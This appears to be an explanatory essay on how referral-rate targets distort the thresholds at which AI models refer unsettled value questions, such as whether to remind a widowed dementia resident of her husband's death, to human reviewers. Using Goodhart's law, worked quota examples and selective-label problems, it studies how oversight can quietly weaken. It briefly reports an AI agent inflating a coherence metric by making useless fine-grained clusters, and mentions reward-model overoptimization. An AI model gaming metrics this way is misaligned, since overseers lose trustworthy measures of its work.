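# How referral-rate targets distort the thresholds at which AI systems refer value questions to people

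## What should a referral threshold track when the question is one of value?

Referral, also called escalation or deferral, means passing a case from an AI system or a front-line worker to a person with more authority or expertise. Call centres and hospitals had to decide which cases to refer long before language models existed, and organisations that put AI systems in front of their staff or customers now face the same problem. Many systems decide using a number called the referral threshold. This number is hardest to choose for questions of value, which ask what someone ought to do, because the person who receives the case may have no correct answer to look up.

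A hypothetical assistant answers 10,000 requests a day for a network of care homes. Most concern rotas, menus, forms and medication times. One comes from a care worker on an evening shift. A resident with dementia has asked where her husband is. He died years ago, and each time staff have told her, she has grieved as if hearing it for the first time. The worker asks whether to tell her again.

The question is a real one. Dignity in Care's *What Would You Do?* (2026), a discussion prompt on a British care forum, describes nearly the same case, and its three colleagues disagree about what to do. One gently reminds the resident each time. Another would say that the husband is at work and will visit later. The third dislikes both approaches and objects that lying to residents damages dignity and trust.

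### The parts of a referral system

A case is one request together with any information the system has about it, such as the resident's care plan and the notes from earlier shifts. The system gives each case a score, which is a proxy for how unsettled the question is. The referral threshold is the score above which a case goes to a reviewer, who might be a senior nurse or the manager of the home. If the husband question scores 0.71 and the threshold is 0.65, the question goes to the reviewer and the care worker waits. If the threshold were 0.75, the assistant would answer alone. The referral rate is the share of cases that go to a reviewer, so 200 referrals out of 10,000 requests is a rate of 2%.

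The assistant still answers cases below the threshold. It may recommend telling the resident, suggest a change of subject, or list some considerations and leave the choice to the worker. Whichever it does, no person with authority sees the question, and usually nobody finds out afterwards that one should have. An operator can count how many of the referred cases needed a person, because the reviewers' queue records them. The cases that needed a person but were never referred are mixed in with 9,800 others that look like finished work. Other homes that send in similar questions are likely to get similar answers, so the network can end up with a policy on telling widows about their husbands that nobody in it adopted.

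### What makes a question unsettled

Unsettledness is the degree to which a value question lacks an agreed answer among the standards and people whose judgement counts. It covers three situations, which often, but not always, occur together.

Informed people may disagree. For *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected deliberate lying with intent to deceive but accepted a "good lie" in certain circumstances, so the care worker must still judge whether this evening's circumstances qualify. Moral theory does not settle the question either. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* contrasts Kant's ban on all lies with the utilitarian view that a lie can be right when it serves the person's interests, and cites earlier work in which more than 90% of carers lied occasionally.

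The governing rules may give no answer. The Alzheimer's Society's *Difficult questions and telling the truth to a person with dementia* tells carers that "there is no right or wrong way to respond to difficult questions", and asks them to work out what is in the person's best interests and to be consistent. In other cases the rules do give an answer but people still disagree with it, so anyone who looked only at the rules would think the question was settled. According to *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, many professional care staff admit to telling lies even where this breaks their codes of practice.

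A value question can also be open because nobody with the authority to decide it has done so. A line in the care plan, agreed between the manager and the family, would settle the question for this resident even if ethicists still disagreed. That decision could still be a poor one, or be made by people whose right to make it is doubtful. Staff in *Care That Matters*, a study of dementia care, reported that they felt forced to lie when relatives had hidden the truth from a resident. One woman who asked for her husband was told that he was at the cottage with their son, though he had died several years before.

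An operator has to say whether the threshold should track disagreement or missing decisions, because the two send different cases to the reviewer. A system that looks for disagreement will refer the husband question every evening, whether or not there is a care plan. A system that looks for a missing decision will refer it once and follow the answer from then on. A good argument for tracking missing decisions is that a reviewer can supply a decision, whereas a care home manager will not end the dispute over benevolent lies. But a bad or outdated decision then goes unreviewed, which seems reason enough to give disagreement some weight as well. How much weight probably depends on what the operator employs the reviewers to do.

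Unsettledness is different from both the chance that the system is wrong and the stakes of the question. If a worker asks which day the chiropodist comes and the two rotas on file conflict, the assistant may well name the wrong day. But a phone call will settle the question, and no value is in dispute. When a resident is choking, her life depends on the next minute, and everyone agrees on what to do. When a resident lays a place at table for her dead mother, very little depends on whether staff play along, yet a team could argue for a week about whether they should.

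An operator may have good reasons to refer likely errors and high-stakes cases as well as value questions. But if it uses the same score for all of them, reviewers can no longer tell from a referral why the case needed a person, and a queue full of conflicting rotas can crowd out the widow's case.

### Why the score is only a proxy

A system can only estimate how unsettled a question is from measures that tend to go with unsettledness, such as how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same question several times, how confident the model is, or how closely the wording resembles cases that staff referred in the past. All of these measures can be misleading. A model trained on text in which one view predominates may give the same answer ten times to a question that divides care teams across the country. A classifier trained on past referrals learns to repeat the choices staff made,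 including their oversights.

Other fields can often check such a proxy later. A hospital can compare a system's flags on scans with the biopsies that follow. The husband question has no equivalent test. If the worker tells the resident and she weeps all night, her distress is evidence of the harm in telling her, but it doesn't settle whether her claim to the truth outweighed that harm.

The obvious substitute is to survey people and measure how much they disagree. The result then depends heavily on what they are asked, as a Japanese study shows. *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia* (Kato, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 508 care managers, the professionals whom Japanese families often consult before telling a relative with dementia that a husband or wife has died. About 83% favoured disclosure, which makes the question look close to settled.

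The managers' conduct suggests the opposite. Among those who had met such cases, 28% had disclosed the death in at most three cases out of ten, 31% in four to seven, and 35% in eight or more (the rest gave no figure). Of the managers who favoured disclosure, about 44% had disclosed in half of their cases or fewer. Kato and colleagues recruited at conferences and workshops, so the sample leans towards senior and motivated people, and their questions were mostly about breaking the news, not repeating it. Even so, an operator looking for training labels for a score could label the question "nearly settled" based on one part of this questionnaire and "wide open" based on another.

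The lack of an answer key is a bigger problem for some meanings of "unsettled" than for others. An operator can look up whether the care plan contains a decision. Judging whether the rules cover a question takes interpretation, and the extent of informed disagreement depends on who counts as informed.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A proxy that works tolerably while people only watch it can stop working once they use it to guide decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart encountered this problem at the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalled that the equations economists used to predict the demand for money became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The worst breakdown was almost always in the equation for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into a joking footnote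 for a 1975 conference in Australia.

Goodhart's law, in its 1975 wording, says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (reproduced in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*). Strathern's version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more useful for referral because it identifies what breaks, which is the statistical relationship between what people can measure and what they want.

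Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relationship between a goal and its proxy can break down. They describe a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and so admits everything for which a proxy M reaches some threshold c. A referral system has almost exactly this form, where G is how unsettled a question is, M is the score and c is the referral threshold.

- Regressional: the score is unsettledness plus noise, and a high score is partly a matter of noise. The reviewers' queue then contains settled questions that a worker happened to word in an alarming way.
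- Extremal: the relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails at the far end. An operator tunes the score on everyday requests, raises the threshold until only freak values pass it, and finds that these are long incident reports which somebody pasted in whole.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy, or something that feeds into it, without touching the goal. The homes adopt a request form with neutral wording, scores fall, and the questions are as open as they were.
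- Adversarial: people with aims of their own work on the proxy. Care workers who dislike waiting for a reviewer learn which words trigger a referral and leave them out.

No choice of score avoids the regressional variant entirely. Suppose unsettledness and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero. The expected unsettledness of a case with score m is then μ + k(m − μ), where μ is the average and k is the variance of unsettledness divided by the sum of the two variances. If the two variances are equal, k is one half, and a case that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in unsettledness. The same shrinkage is more worrying at the bottom of the scale. A case that scores two points below average is expected to be only one point below, so the requests that look safest to leave to the assistant are, on average, less settled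 than their scores suggest.

With normal noise, a higher score still means a more unsettled case on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. In a referral system with such noise, raising the threshold past some point would fill the queue with less unsettled cases. An operator cannot tell from the scores alone whether its errors have this shape. It would need to compare the scores with how unsettled the cases actually are, and there is no answer key for that.

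*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant from language model training. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, may learn to favour length. Selecting for high predicted ratings then produces longer answers of the same quality. A referral score could similarly come to depend on the length of requests, and a care home that told its staff to write briefly would then lower its scores without resolving any value questions.

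*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the fourfold scheme because regressional error does not feel like what the original law was about. The objection has some force for referral, since noise misplaces cases under any threshold. This includes a fixed-standard threshold, which the operator sets by deciding what a case must be like to need a person and then leaves alone, however many referrals result. A referral-rate target does not cause those mistakes, so the case against targets has to be that they add more.

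### Two proxies that can fail separately

Managers who oversee such a system judge how well it runs by its referral rate and seldom look at scores. A rising rate suggests that the assistant cannot cope or that reviewers soon won't be able to, and a rate near zero suggests that almost nothing reaches a person. The rate is a reasonable warning sign, but using it this way makes it a second proxy with a different goal, and either proxy can fail while the other looks healthy.

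Suppose that 200 of the day's 10,000 requests are unsettled. A system that refers exactly those 200 has a referral rate of 2%, and so does a system that refers 200 conflicting rotas and misses every unsettled case. The rate doesn't show that the second system's score has failed completely. A rate target can also cause failures when the score ranks every case correctly. If an operator lets the threshold rise to keep referrals at 2% through a flu outbreak, most of that week's hard questions about visits and last goodbyes are left to the assistant.

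Adding further measures, the natural repair, does not always work. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to improve the coherence of a hierarchy of clusters and found that it could raise the coherence figure simply by making more and finer clusters, until the deepest levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. Its developers limited the number of levels and added another metric. In 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the three criteria for a usable result still never held at the same time, and the developers concluded that the criteria themselves conflicted and that tuning was not the cause. A care-home network that asks for every unsettled question to reach a person, and also for a referral rate of 2%, may have created a similar conflict, because its reviewers may not be able to handle every question that needs them.

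## What happens to the threshold when it is set to hit a referral rate?

Suppose the care-home network employs enough senior nurses to answer about 980 questions a day. Its operator can set the referral threshold in broadly three ways. On an ordinary day all three can give the same score, but they give different scores when the case mix changes, that is, when the proportions of settled and unsettled questions differ from usual.

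### A standard, a price or a quota

An operator with a fixed standard has to find the score that best separates cases that need a person from the rest. It might ask senior nurses to read a few hundred old questions and mark the ones the assistant should not have answered alone. If twice as many questions score above the threshold in March as in February, the nurses get twice as many.

Under a cost rule, an operator assigns one cost to a review and another to an error, and the system refers a decision whenever the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for a language model that either acts on its own prediction or hands the decision to a person. Let p be the model's chance of being right, r the cost of a review and e the cost of an error. Referring costs r. Acting alone costs nothing if the model is right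 and e if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)e. The model should therefore refer when r < (1 − p)e, which is the same as p < 1 − r/e. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should refer whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If an error costs twenty times as much, the threshold is 95%.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, credit the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. They show how much the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, using a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They count a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as three. If the reviewer is always right, the model should refer a prediction of "safe" once the chance of error passes 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only once it passes 33%.

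The rule also needs an accurate p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any consistent bias in p raises the expected loss. If a model overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points and is told to refer questions below 75%, it will in effect refer only those where its true chance is below 65%.

The rule has to be adapted for value questions, because they may have no right answer. The natural substitute for the chance of being right is the chance that the question is settled, and the substitute for an error is an unsettled question that the assistant answers alone. The operator then has to state how many reviews it would accept to prevent one such answer, a number that every threshold implies.

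With a quota, the operator chooses the referral rate, and the threshold is whatever score produces it. For a rate q, the threshold t is the score that a share q of the day's cases exceed, which is the (1 − q) quantile. For a referral rate of 9.8%, t is the 90.2nd percentile of the day's scores. Whether a case goes to a person therefore depends on its rank among the day's cases. A question that scores 1.8 may reach a nurse on a day when few others score that high, but stay with the assistant on a day when many do.

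### Two days with the same referral rate

This example again uses 10,000 requests a day, but with more unsettled questions so that the effects are easy to see. The scores of settled questions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of unsettled questions have the same distribution, but with a mean of 2. The score is informative but far from perfect, since 69% of unsettled questions score above 1.5, but so do about 7% of settled ones.

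On day one, 500 questions are unsettled. With the threshold at 1.5, the assistant refers about 980 questions, including 346 of the unsettled ones, and answers the other 154 unsettled questions itself. The yield, or the share of referred questions that needed a person, is 35%.

Day two falls in a flu outbreak, and 1,500 requests are unsettled. If the threshold stays at 1.5, the assistant refers about 1,605 requests and misses 463 of the unsettled ones. If the operator instead holds referrals at 980, the threshold has to rise to about 1.97, and the assistant misses about 730.

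A manager who watches only the referral rate sees 9.8% on both days. If the manager also watches the yield, its rise from 35% to 79% looks like a great improvement in the score, but misses have grown almost fivefold.

The quota caused only part of that growth. Misses would have tripled without it, because three times as many unsettled questions arrived, and the quota added about 267 more. The miss rate, the share of unsettled questions that the assistant does not refer, separates the two effects. It is 31% on both days under the fixed threshold but rises from 31% to 49% under the quota.

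The quota also changes how likely a question must be to be unsettled before the assistant refers it to a nurse. With these two curves, the odds that a question with score s is unsettled are the day's ratio of unsettled to settled questions multiplied by e^(2s − 2). On day one, a question exactly at the threshold has a 12.5% chance of being unsettled. An operator who refers questions from 12.5% upwards is acting as if one miss is as bad as eight reviews. On day two, a question exactly at the quota's threshold has a 55% chance, so the assistant keeps some questions that are more likely than not to be unsettled. The operator is now acting as if one miss is less bad than two reviews. That is less than a quarter of the weight given to a miss on day one, though nobody at the network decided that misses matter less during an outbreak.

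An operator who really considered one miss as bad as eight reviews would move the threshold the other way. When more of the arriving questions are unsettled, any given score is stronger grounds for referral, so the operator would lower the threshold on day two to about 0.89. The assistant would then refer nearly 2,900 questions and miss about 200. The operator would have to notice that the case mix had changed, and would need three times as many nurses. The fixed threshold requires neither, but it is somewhat too strict on busy days and too lax on slow ones.

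### The quiet day

When few requests are unsettled, a quota does the opposite damage by pushing the threshold too low. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 requests are unsettled. The fixed threshold would refer about 730 questions. To fill the quota of 980, the threshold must fall to about 1.33, and the nurses receive about 905 settled questions and 75 unsettled ones. The extra 250 reviews catch about six unsettled questions that the fixed threshold would have missed.

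The table shows all three days. Its cost rule counts a miss as equal to eight reviews, so it matches the other two rules on day one.

| Day and rule | Threshold | Referred | Unsettled among them | Missed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one (500 unsettled), all rules | 1.50 | 980 | 346 | 154 | 35% |
| Day two (1,500), fixed standard | 1.50 | 1,605 | 1,037 | 463 | 65% |
| Day two, quota | 1.97 | 980 | 771 | 729 | 79% |
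| Day two, cost rule | 0.89 | 2,876 | 1,298 | 202 | 45% |
| Quiet day (100), fixed standard | 1.50 | 730 | 69 | 31 | 9% |
| Quiet day, quota | 1.33 | 980 | 75 | 25 | 8% |
| Quiet day, cost rule | 2.32 | 137 | 37 | 63 | 27% |

Whether the extra reviews are a waste depends on what the nurses would otherwise be doing. If one miss is worth eight reviews, six misses are worth 48, so 250 reviews is far too many. But if the network pays its nurses by the shift and they have nothing else to do, the only significant downside of a review is the care worker's wait, and filling the quota is defensible.

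A number such as 980 can also be a ceiling, which changes what happens on the quiet day. Yu and colleagues separate the two meanings in their experiments. Under a forced review rate, every policy reviews exactly the chosen share of cases, including those where the review costs more than it saves. Under a limit of "at most" that share, reviewers can stop when no worthwhile case is left, and the result can't be worse as long as the estimated savings are right. A ceiling of 980 would solve only half of the problem, because it would make no difference to the fixed standard or the cost rule on the quiet day but would limit referrals under either of them on day two.

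### Thresholds that follow a budget

Engineers routinely set thresholds this way and mostly say so openly. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* described a service in which people checked data that software had extracted from documents. The listed features included confidence-threshold filters, whose stated purpose was "to limit the number of documents" that went to human review.

The practice is especially clear where a small language model passes hard requests to a larger, more expensive one. The budget is money and no person is involved, but the threshold is calculated in the same way. *RouteLLM* (2024), an early system of this kind, chooses several percentages of requests to send to the larger model, finds the threshold that produces each percentage, and evaluates its router at each one.

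*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step the small model proposes an action, and a program computes the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the words the model produced. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the large model chooses the action. To set the threshold, the researchers fix K, the average number of large-model calls they want per episode. They run the small model alone through a set of practice episodes, treat every uncertainty value that occurs as a candidate threshold, and keep the one that would have produced an average closest to K. Nobody decides how uncertain a step must be to need the large model. On this task, handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the large model's own success rate.

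Piatrashyn and colleagues also ran into a small version of the day-two problem. Once the large model takes some of the steps, the agent reaches different situations, the uncertainty scores shift, and the number of calls no longer quite matches K. The mismatch was minor in their experiments. To remove it, they suggest a warm-up run that continuously updates the threshold until the average number of calls matches K. This is sensible when cost is the only concern. But if the same loop were left running in service in a care-home network, it would raise the threshold during every outbreak to keep the average on target.

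Human reviewers have limited time, and one way to account for this is to let the cost of a referral depend on the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can refer questions to a pool of experts with limited speed. The optimal policy has the form of the cost rule, but it replaces the fixed review cost with the marginal cost of a referral, which is the cost of the review plus that of the expected delay to the cases behind it. Suppose an error costs 4 and a review costs 1. The model then refers questions it has less than a 75% chance of getting right if a referral delays no other case, but only those below 50% if the delay would add another 1 to the cost. It refers nothing when the queue is full.

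This is better than a quota in one respect, because the operator has to put a figure on the harm from delay and can argue about it. But the care worker's chance of reaching a nurse with the widow's question still depends on how many other homes have asked something that evening.

Another approach is to assign a whole batch of cases at once. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested this on bank account applications, some of them fraudulent. Each batch stood for a period such as a working day, because a workload that balances over a month can still be too much on a single day. A program divided each batch between a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts to maximise the expected number of correct decisions, with a set number of cases for each analyst. The classifier and each analyst received about a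 tenth of the cases, though the shares varied in some runs. On average, the method cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4%. Alves and colleagues note that the set number could instead be a maximum, which would let the program send analysts fewer cases on a quiet day.

### Is a quota the best use of scarce reviewers?

An operator could argue that none of this is a distortion. If 1,605 questions deserve an answer but the nurses can handle only 980, the sensible course is to rank the questions and send the nurses the top 980.

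Two mathematical results support this. Yu and colleagues prove that, with room for k reviews, the policy that minimizes total loss refers the k cases where review reduces loss most, or fewer if review would help in fewer than k. This follows because each referral changes the total loss by an amount that doesn't depend on which other cases are referred. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) reaches a similar result for caseworkers who see cases one at a time and may override an official recommendation only a limited number of times. The best policy is to use an override when the gain exceeds the value of saving it for later. With two cases to come and one override left, that value is the share of cases worth overriding multiplied by their average gain. The gain needed to justify an override therefore rises when worthwhile cases become more common, just as the quota's threshold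 does on day two.

Caseworkers seem to behave somewhat like this. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that overrides in favour of a scarce form of housing rose when recent departures had freed places and fell when that housing was congested. This suggests that front-line discretion follows capacity even when nobody programs it to, although they treat the pattern as descriptive and an override is not a referral.

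The quota also does better on this point in the worked example. If the operator kept the threshold at 1.5 on day two and the nurses answered the first 980 of the 1,605 questions to arrive, they would see about 634 unsettled questions, compared with 771 under the quota. Raising the threshold therefore lets the same staff see 137 more unsettled questions, and care workers at the back of the queue don't wait for answers they won't get.

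So the defence holds if the number of reviews really is fixed and the ranking is good. The quality of the ranking matters a lot. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares methods for choosing which parts of a computer's outline of a medical image a person should check. With 10% of the material going to review, which the paper calls a realistic clinical level, one method removed 43% of the errors and another removed 15%. Much current research accepts the number of reviews as given and tries to improve the choice of cases. *PairAudit* (2026), for instance, changes which cases reviewers see but not how many.

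Rankings of cases for review can fail just when an operator relies on them. When Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten other measuring stations, it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. They then imposed fixed review rates with simulated reviewers, and no ranking method was best throughout. Even on the original river, one method did best when reviewers took 5–10% of cases, another at 15–20% and another at 30–50%, so an operator that changes its quota may also need to change its ranking score.

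An outbreak could have a similar effect in the care homes. Suppose the 1,000 additional unsettled questions on day two are of an unfamiliar kind and score no higher than settled ones. The distribution of scores is then the same as on day one, so the quota leaves the threshold at 1.5. The assistant refers 980 questions and misses about 1,090 of the 1,500 unsettled ones. A fixed threshold would do no better, because the fault is in the score. But an operator who defended the quota by saying that nurses see the most important cases would be wrong, and neither the referral rate nor the threshold would show the error.

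The result also depends on what the system ranks by. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with two kinds of request. Upgrading to the stronger model raises quality from 0.79 to 0.80 for the first kind and from 0.81 to 1.00 for the second. A system that upgrades the requests the cheap model handles worst would pick the first kind and gain almost nothing. Likewise, the most unsettled questions in a care home may not be the ones a nurse can do most about. Questions also differ in how long they take to review, which the simple proofs leave out.

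The proof is also weaker for value questions because their savings are not independent. If forty homes ask on the same evening whether a dying resident's family may break the visiting rules, one decision from the network's manager could settle all forty. Ranking by score puts these nearly identical questions together at the top of the list, where they use up forty reviews. Reviewing the top 980 questions is then a poor use of 980 reviews, even if every score is accurate.

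Even if the ranking is good, the quota changes what it means when the assistant does not refer a question. On day one, about one in 58 of the questions it keeps is unsettled, so a care worker who assumes that a kept question is routine will seldom be wrong. On day two, under the quota, about one in 12 is unsettled. An inspector who later reads the records can't tell whether the assistant kept a question because it was settled or because 980 others scored higher.

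A network that openly rationed referrals would keep the standard at 1.5, send the top 980 questions to the nurses, and record that another 625 met the standard but did not reach a person. The manager could use that figure to justify hiring more nurses, or could accept the shortage knowingly. If the network instead raises the threshold to 1.97, the same 625 questions still do not reach a person, but the records show them as not needing one.

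The error is also hard to discover from the system's own data. Saketos and colleagues point out that expert verdicts exist only for referred cases. If a system becomes overconfident about a class of questions, it stops referring them and so stops receiving the verdicts that would correct its overconfidence. Their algorithm guards against this by using a worst-case estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough verdicts, so it refers more cases at the start. An operator that holds referrals to a fixed number cannot make those extra referrals.

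## Why do referrals drift towards cases that are cheap to review?

Every referral counts the same towards the care-home network's quota of 980. But a nurse can find out in a few minutes which of two rotas is correct, while the question about the widow's husband may take her an hour and a call to the family. When reviewers are short of time, this difference in review time affects which cases reach them, even if nobody intends it to.

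### What a hard question costs

Clinical ethics consultation, in which hospital staff take a moral problem to an ethicist or a committee, gives some idea of how long it can take people to review a value question. *Types of Ethical Problems and Expertise in Clinical Ethics Consultation in Psychiatry* reports on four observed consultations, which lasted between 75 minutes and two and a half hours.

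Such consultations also need several people. *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* describes 24 cases, each with one to four meetings. Physicians took part in all of them, nurses in 18 and relatives in 13. The median time from the first meeting to a recommendation was one day, and the longest was seven. In *Establishing Clinical Ethics Committees in Primary Care*, a study of Norwegian municipal care, the full committee took part in 36 of 50 cases, and no member handled a case alone. A ninety-minute meeting of four people takes six hours of staff time.

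Reviewers may spend all this time and still not reach a clear answer. In five of the most complex Norwegian cases, the committee's report did not state the ethical issue clearly. Reviewers may also disagree with each other, as the three colleagues in the British discussion prompt did. Mathematical models of referral tend to leave out these difficulties. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, assume that human reviewers can see how harmful a post really is.

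Both papers allow for differences in review time. Lykouris and Weng let the speed of review depend on the type of post, since a text may be quicker to check than a video. Saketos and colleagues suggest, as an extension of their model, that the questions a language model is least confident about may also be harder to review. If so, the cases that most need review also take the longest.

The consultation figures are probably near the top of the range, because staff seldom convene a committee for a problem they can solve themselves. A senior nurse on the phone would answer many value questions much faster, but an hour seems a reasonable guess for a hard one if she has to read the care plan and ring the resident's daughter.

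Hard questions are also easy to drop when staff are busy. *Exploration of clinical ethics consultation in Uganda* quotes an employee of a cancer institute on its tumour board, which meets for about two hours and can spend 35 minutes on one patient. The employee said the board doesn't get through all its patients, so it has no time for ethical issues. *Making more protected time for clinical ethics work* (2023) reports that, across 104 children's hospitals, more paid hours for ethics staff went with more consultations. This is only an association, and busier hospitals may have more of both. But it fits the idea that the number of hard questions people raise depends partly on whether anyone has time to answer them.

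### Six hundred minutes

Suppose one of the network's review desks has 600 minutes a day. A hard case takes 60 minutes and an easy one takes 3, and more of each arrive than the desk can handle. With no target, the desk can spend the day on ten hard cases.

Management then asks for 200 reviews a day, perhaps to show an inspector that people are overseeing the assistant. Two hundred easy cases take the desk's full 600 minutes, so it can meet the target only by reviewing no hard cases. A target of 100 allows five hard cases and 95 easy ones, which together take 585 minutes. A target of N reviews allows (600 − 3N)/57 hard cases, rounded down, because each hard case takes 57 minutes longer than the easy one it replaces. Any target above 181 rules out hard cases.

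This drift happens only if the target is a minimum or an exact number. A desk that may review at most 100 cases can still spend the whole day on ten hard ones.

An operator can meet a target of 200 by adjusting the score until enough short cases pass the threshold. Reviewers who choose their own cases from a shared queue may produce the same result without any change to the system. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, studied how doctors chose patients in the emergency department of a large American hospital. Using records of more than 90,000 visits, they reconstructed which patients were waiting each time a doctor picked one. For each additional patient already in a doctor's care, the odds rose by 18% that the doctor would next pick an easy case, meaning a patient whom the triage nurse had rated as less acutely ill.

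Easy patients left sooner, so the habit helped in the short run. But over the two years of data, the doctors who most tended to pick easy cases under pressure were less productive than their colleagues. KC and colleagues think these doctors may have learned less because they avoided difficult work, though doctors who differ in this habit may well differ in other ways too. The paper also reports a laboratory experiment, which is best left aside because it was run by Francesca Gino, whose data in other papers have come into question. Staats says on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data, that she had no part in the hospital study.

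The analogy with referral is imperfect because a patient whom one doctor skips stays in the queue until another picks her. If the review desk keeps skipping the widow's question, the care worker will have to act on the assistant's answer or her own judgement.

### Worth per minute

Replacing the count target with a goal of doing as much good as possible in 600 minutes can still leave hard cases unreviewed. Suppose a manager estimates that reviewing a hard case, which takes 60 minutes, is worth 10, and reviewing an easy one, which takes 3 minutes, is worth 1. Easy cases are then worth twice as much per minute, so 200 of them are worth 200 in total, while ten hard cases are worth 100. The desk should therefore review no hard cases, just as it did under the count target of 200.

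If her estimates are right, this is efficient and needs no correction. Easy cases can matter a great deal, since a three-minute check may stop a resident from getting the same medicine twice. The desk also returns to hard cases once the easy ones run out. If only 100 easy cases arrive, they take 300 minutes, leaving another 300 for five hard ones.

Putting easy cases first is a mistake if a hard case is worth more than 20, rather than the 10 the manager estimated, because a hard case takes twenty times as long as an easy one. She can easily make this mistake because she has little to base her estimate on. A corrected rota prevents a visible muddle the next morning, but the widow with dementia can't tell anyone that she got a better answer than the assistant would have given, and reasonable staff might disagree about whether it was better.

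The manager may also count the benefit of a hard decision only once, even though an answer in the care plan also guides staff on later evenings. If the decision is worth 10 each evening it is used, one hour of review has produced 30 after three evenings, or 0.5 per minute, which is better than the easy cases. A record that credits each review only with its effect on that day's request would still show 10.

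The rule in the worked example of the two days, where the operator treated one miss as being as bad as eight reviews, has a similar problem. If a typical review takes three minutes, a miss is as bad as losing 24 minutes of a nurse's time. A 60-minute review is then never worthwhile, even when the question is certain to be unsettled. The operator may have meant only that misses are fairly serious, and chosen the number with easy reviews in mind.

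A simulation by Saketos and colleagues shows that a system can score perfectly on the standard measure of performance while referring nothing. They set the cost of a wrong answer at 2 and raised the cost of a review. When reviews were free, the system referred 48.7% of questions and got 90% right, counting those that experts answered. At a review cost of 1, it referred 18.7% and got 80% right. At a cost of 3, it referred nothing and got about a third wrong. Its score was still perfect because the standard measure, regret, is the additional cost compared with the best policy for the stated costs. When a review costs more than any error, the best policy also refers nothing, so regret is zero. Regret would also be zero if the operator had set the cost of errors too low.

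### What a system learns from the cases it refers

An operator who wants better figures might retrain the system on the reviewers' verdicts, but reviewers give verdicts only on the cases that reach them.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this difficulty its usual name and illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a program that predicts their outcomes well may do badly on the people whom judges kept in jail. The same problem affects tests of a system, because the test data come from the decision process that people hope to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

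*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem in terms of probabilities. Let X be what the system can observe about a case, let Y = 1 mean that the case needs a person, and let D = 1 mean that someone selected it for review. The operator wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a case with those features needs a person. Training on verdicts yields P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among selected cases only. When people select the cases, the two can differ because people notice things that are not in X. For example, a care worker may ask for a nurse because of a resident's facial expression, which the system can't observe.

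When a threshold selects cases using X alone, the two probabilities are equal above the threshold, but there are no verdicts below it. Statistical corrections for biased samples usually give more weight to kinds of case that were unlikely to enter the sample. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable. A strict referral threshold violates it, because even a case just below the threshold has no chance of entering the sample.

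The effect on performance can be large. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this problem at a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome of a call becomes known only if a worker follows it up. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse than it did when all outcomes were available. A model that predicted the workers' decisions was unaffected, because those decisions are always recorded, but it can only repeat what the workers already do.

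Saketos and colleagues measured what happens when a system keeps learning in this way. They gave it 100,000 medical exam questions, set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, and compared their cautious algorithm with a greedy version that treated the average of the verdicts so far as accurate. The greedy version's regret was about 2,240, against 100 for the cautious one. In a longer test of 200,000 questions, the greedy version's regret roughly doubled to about 4,700, while the cautious version's was 115, so experience alone does not correct the mistake.

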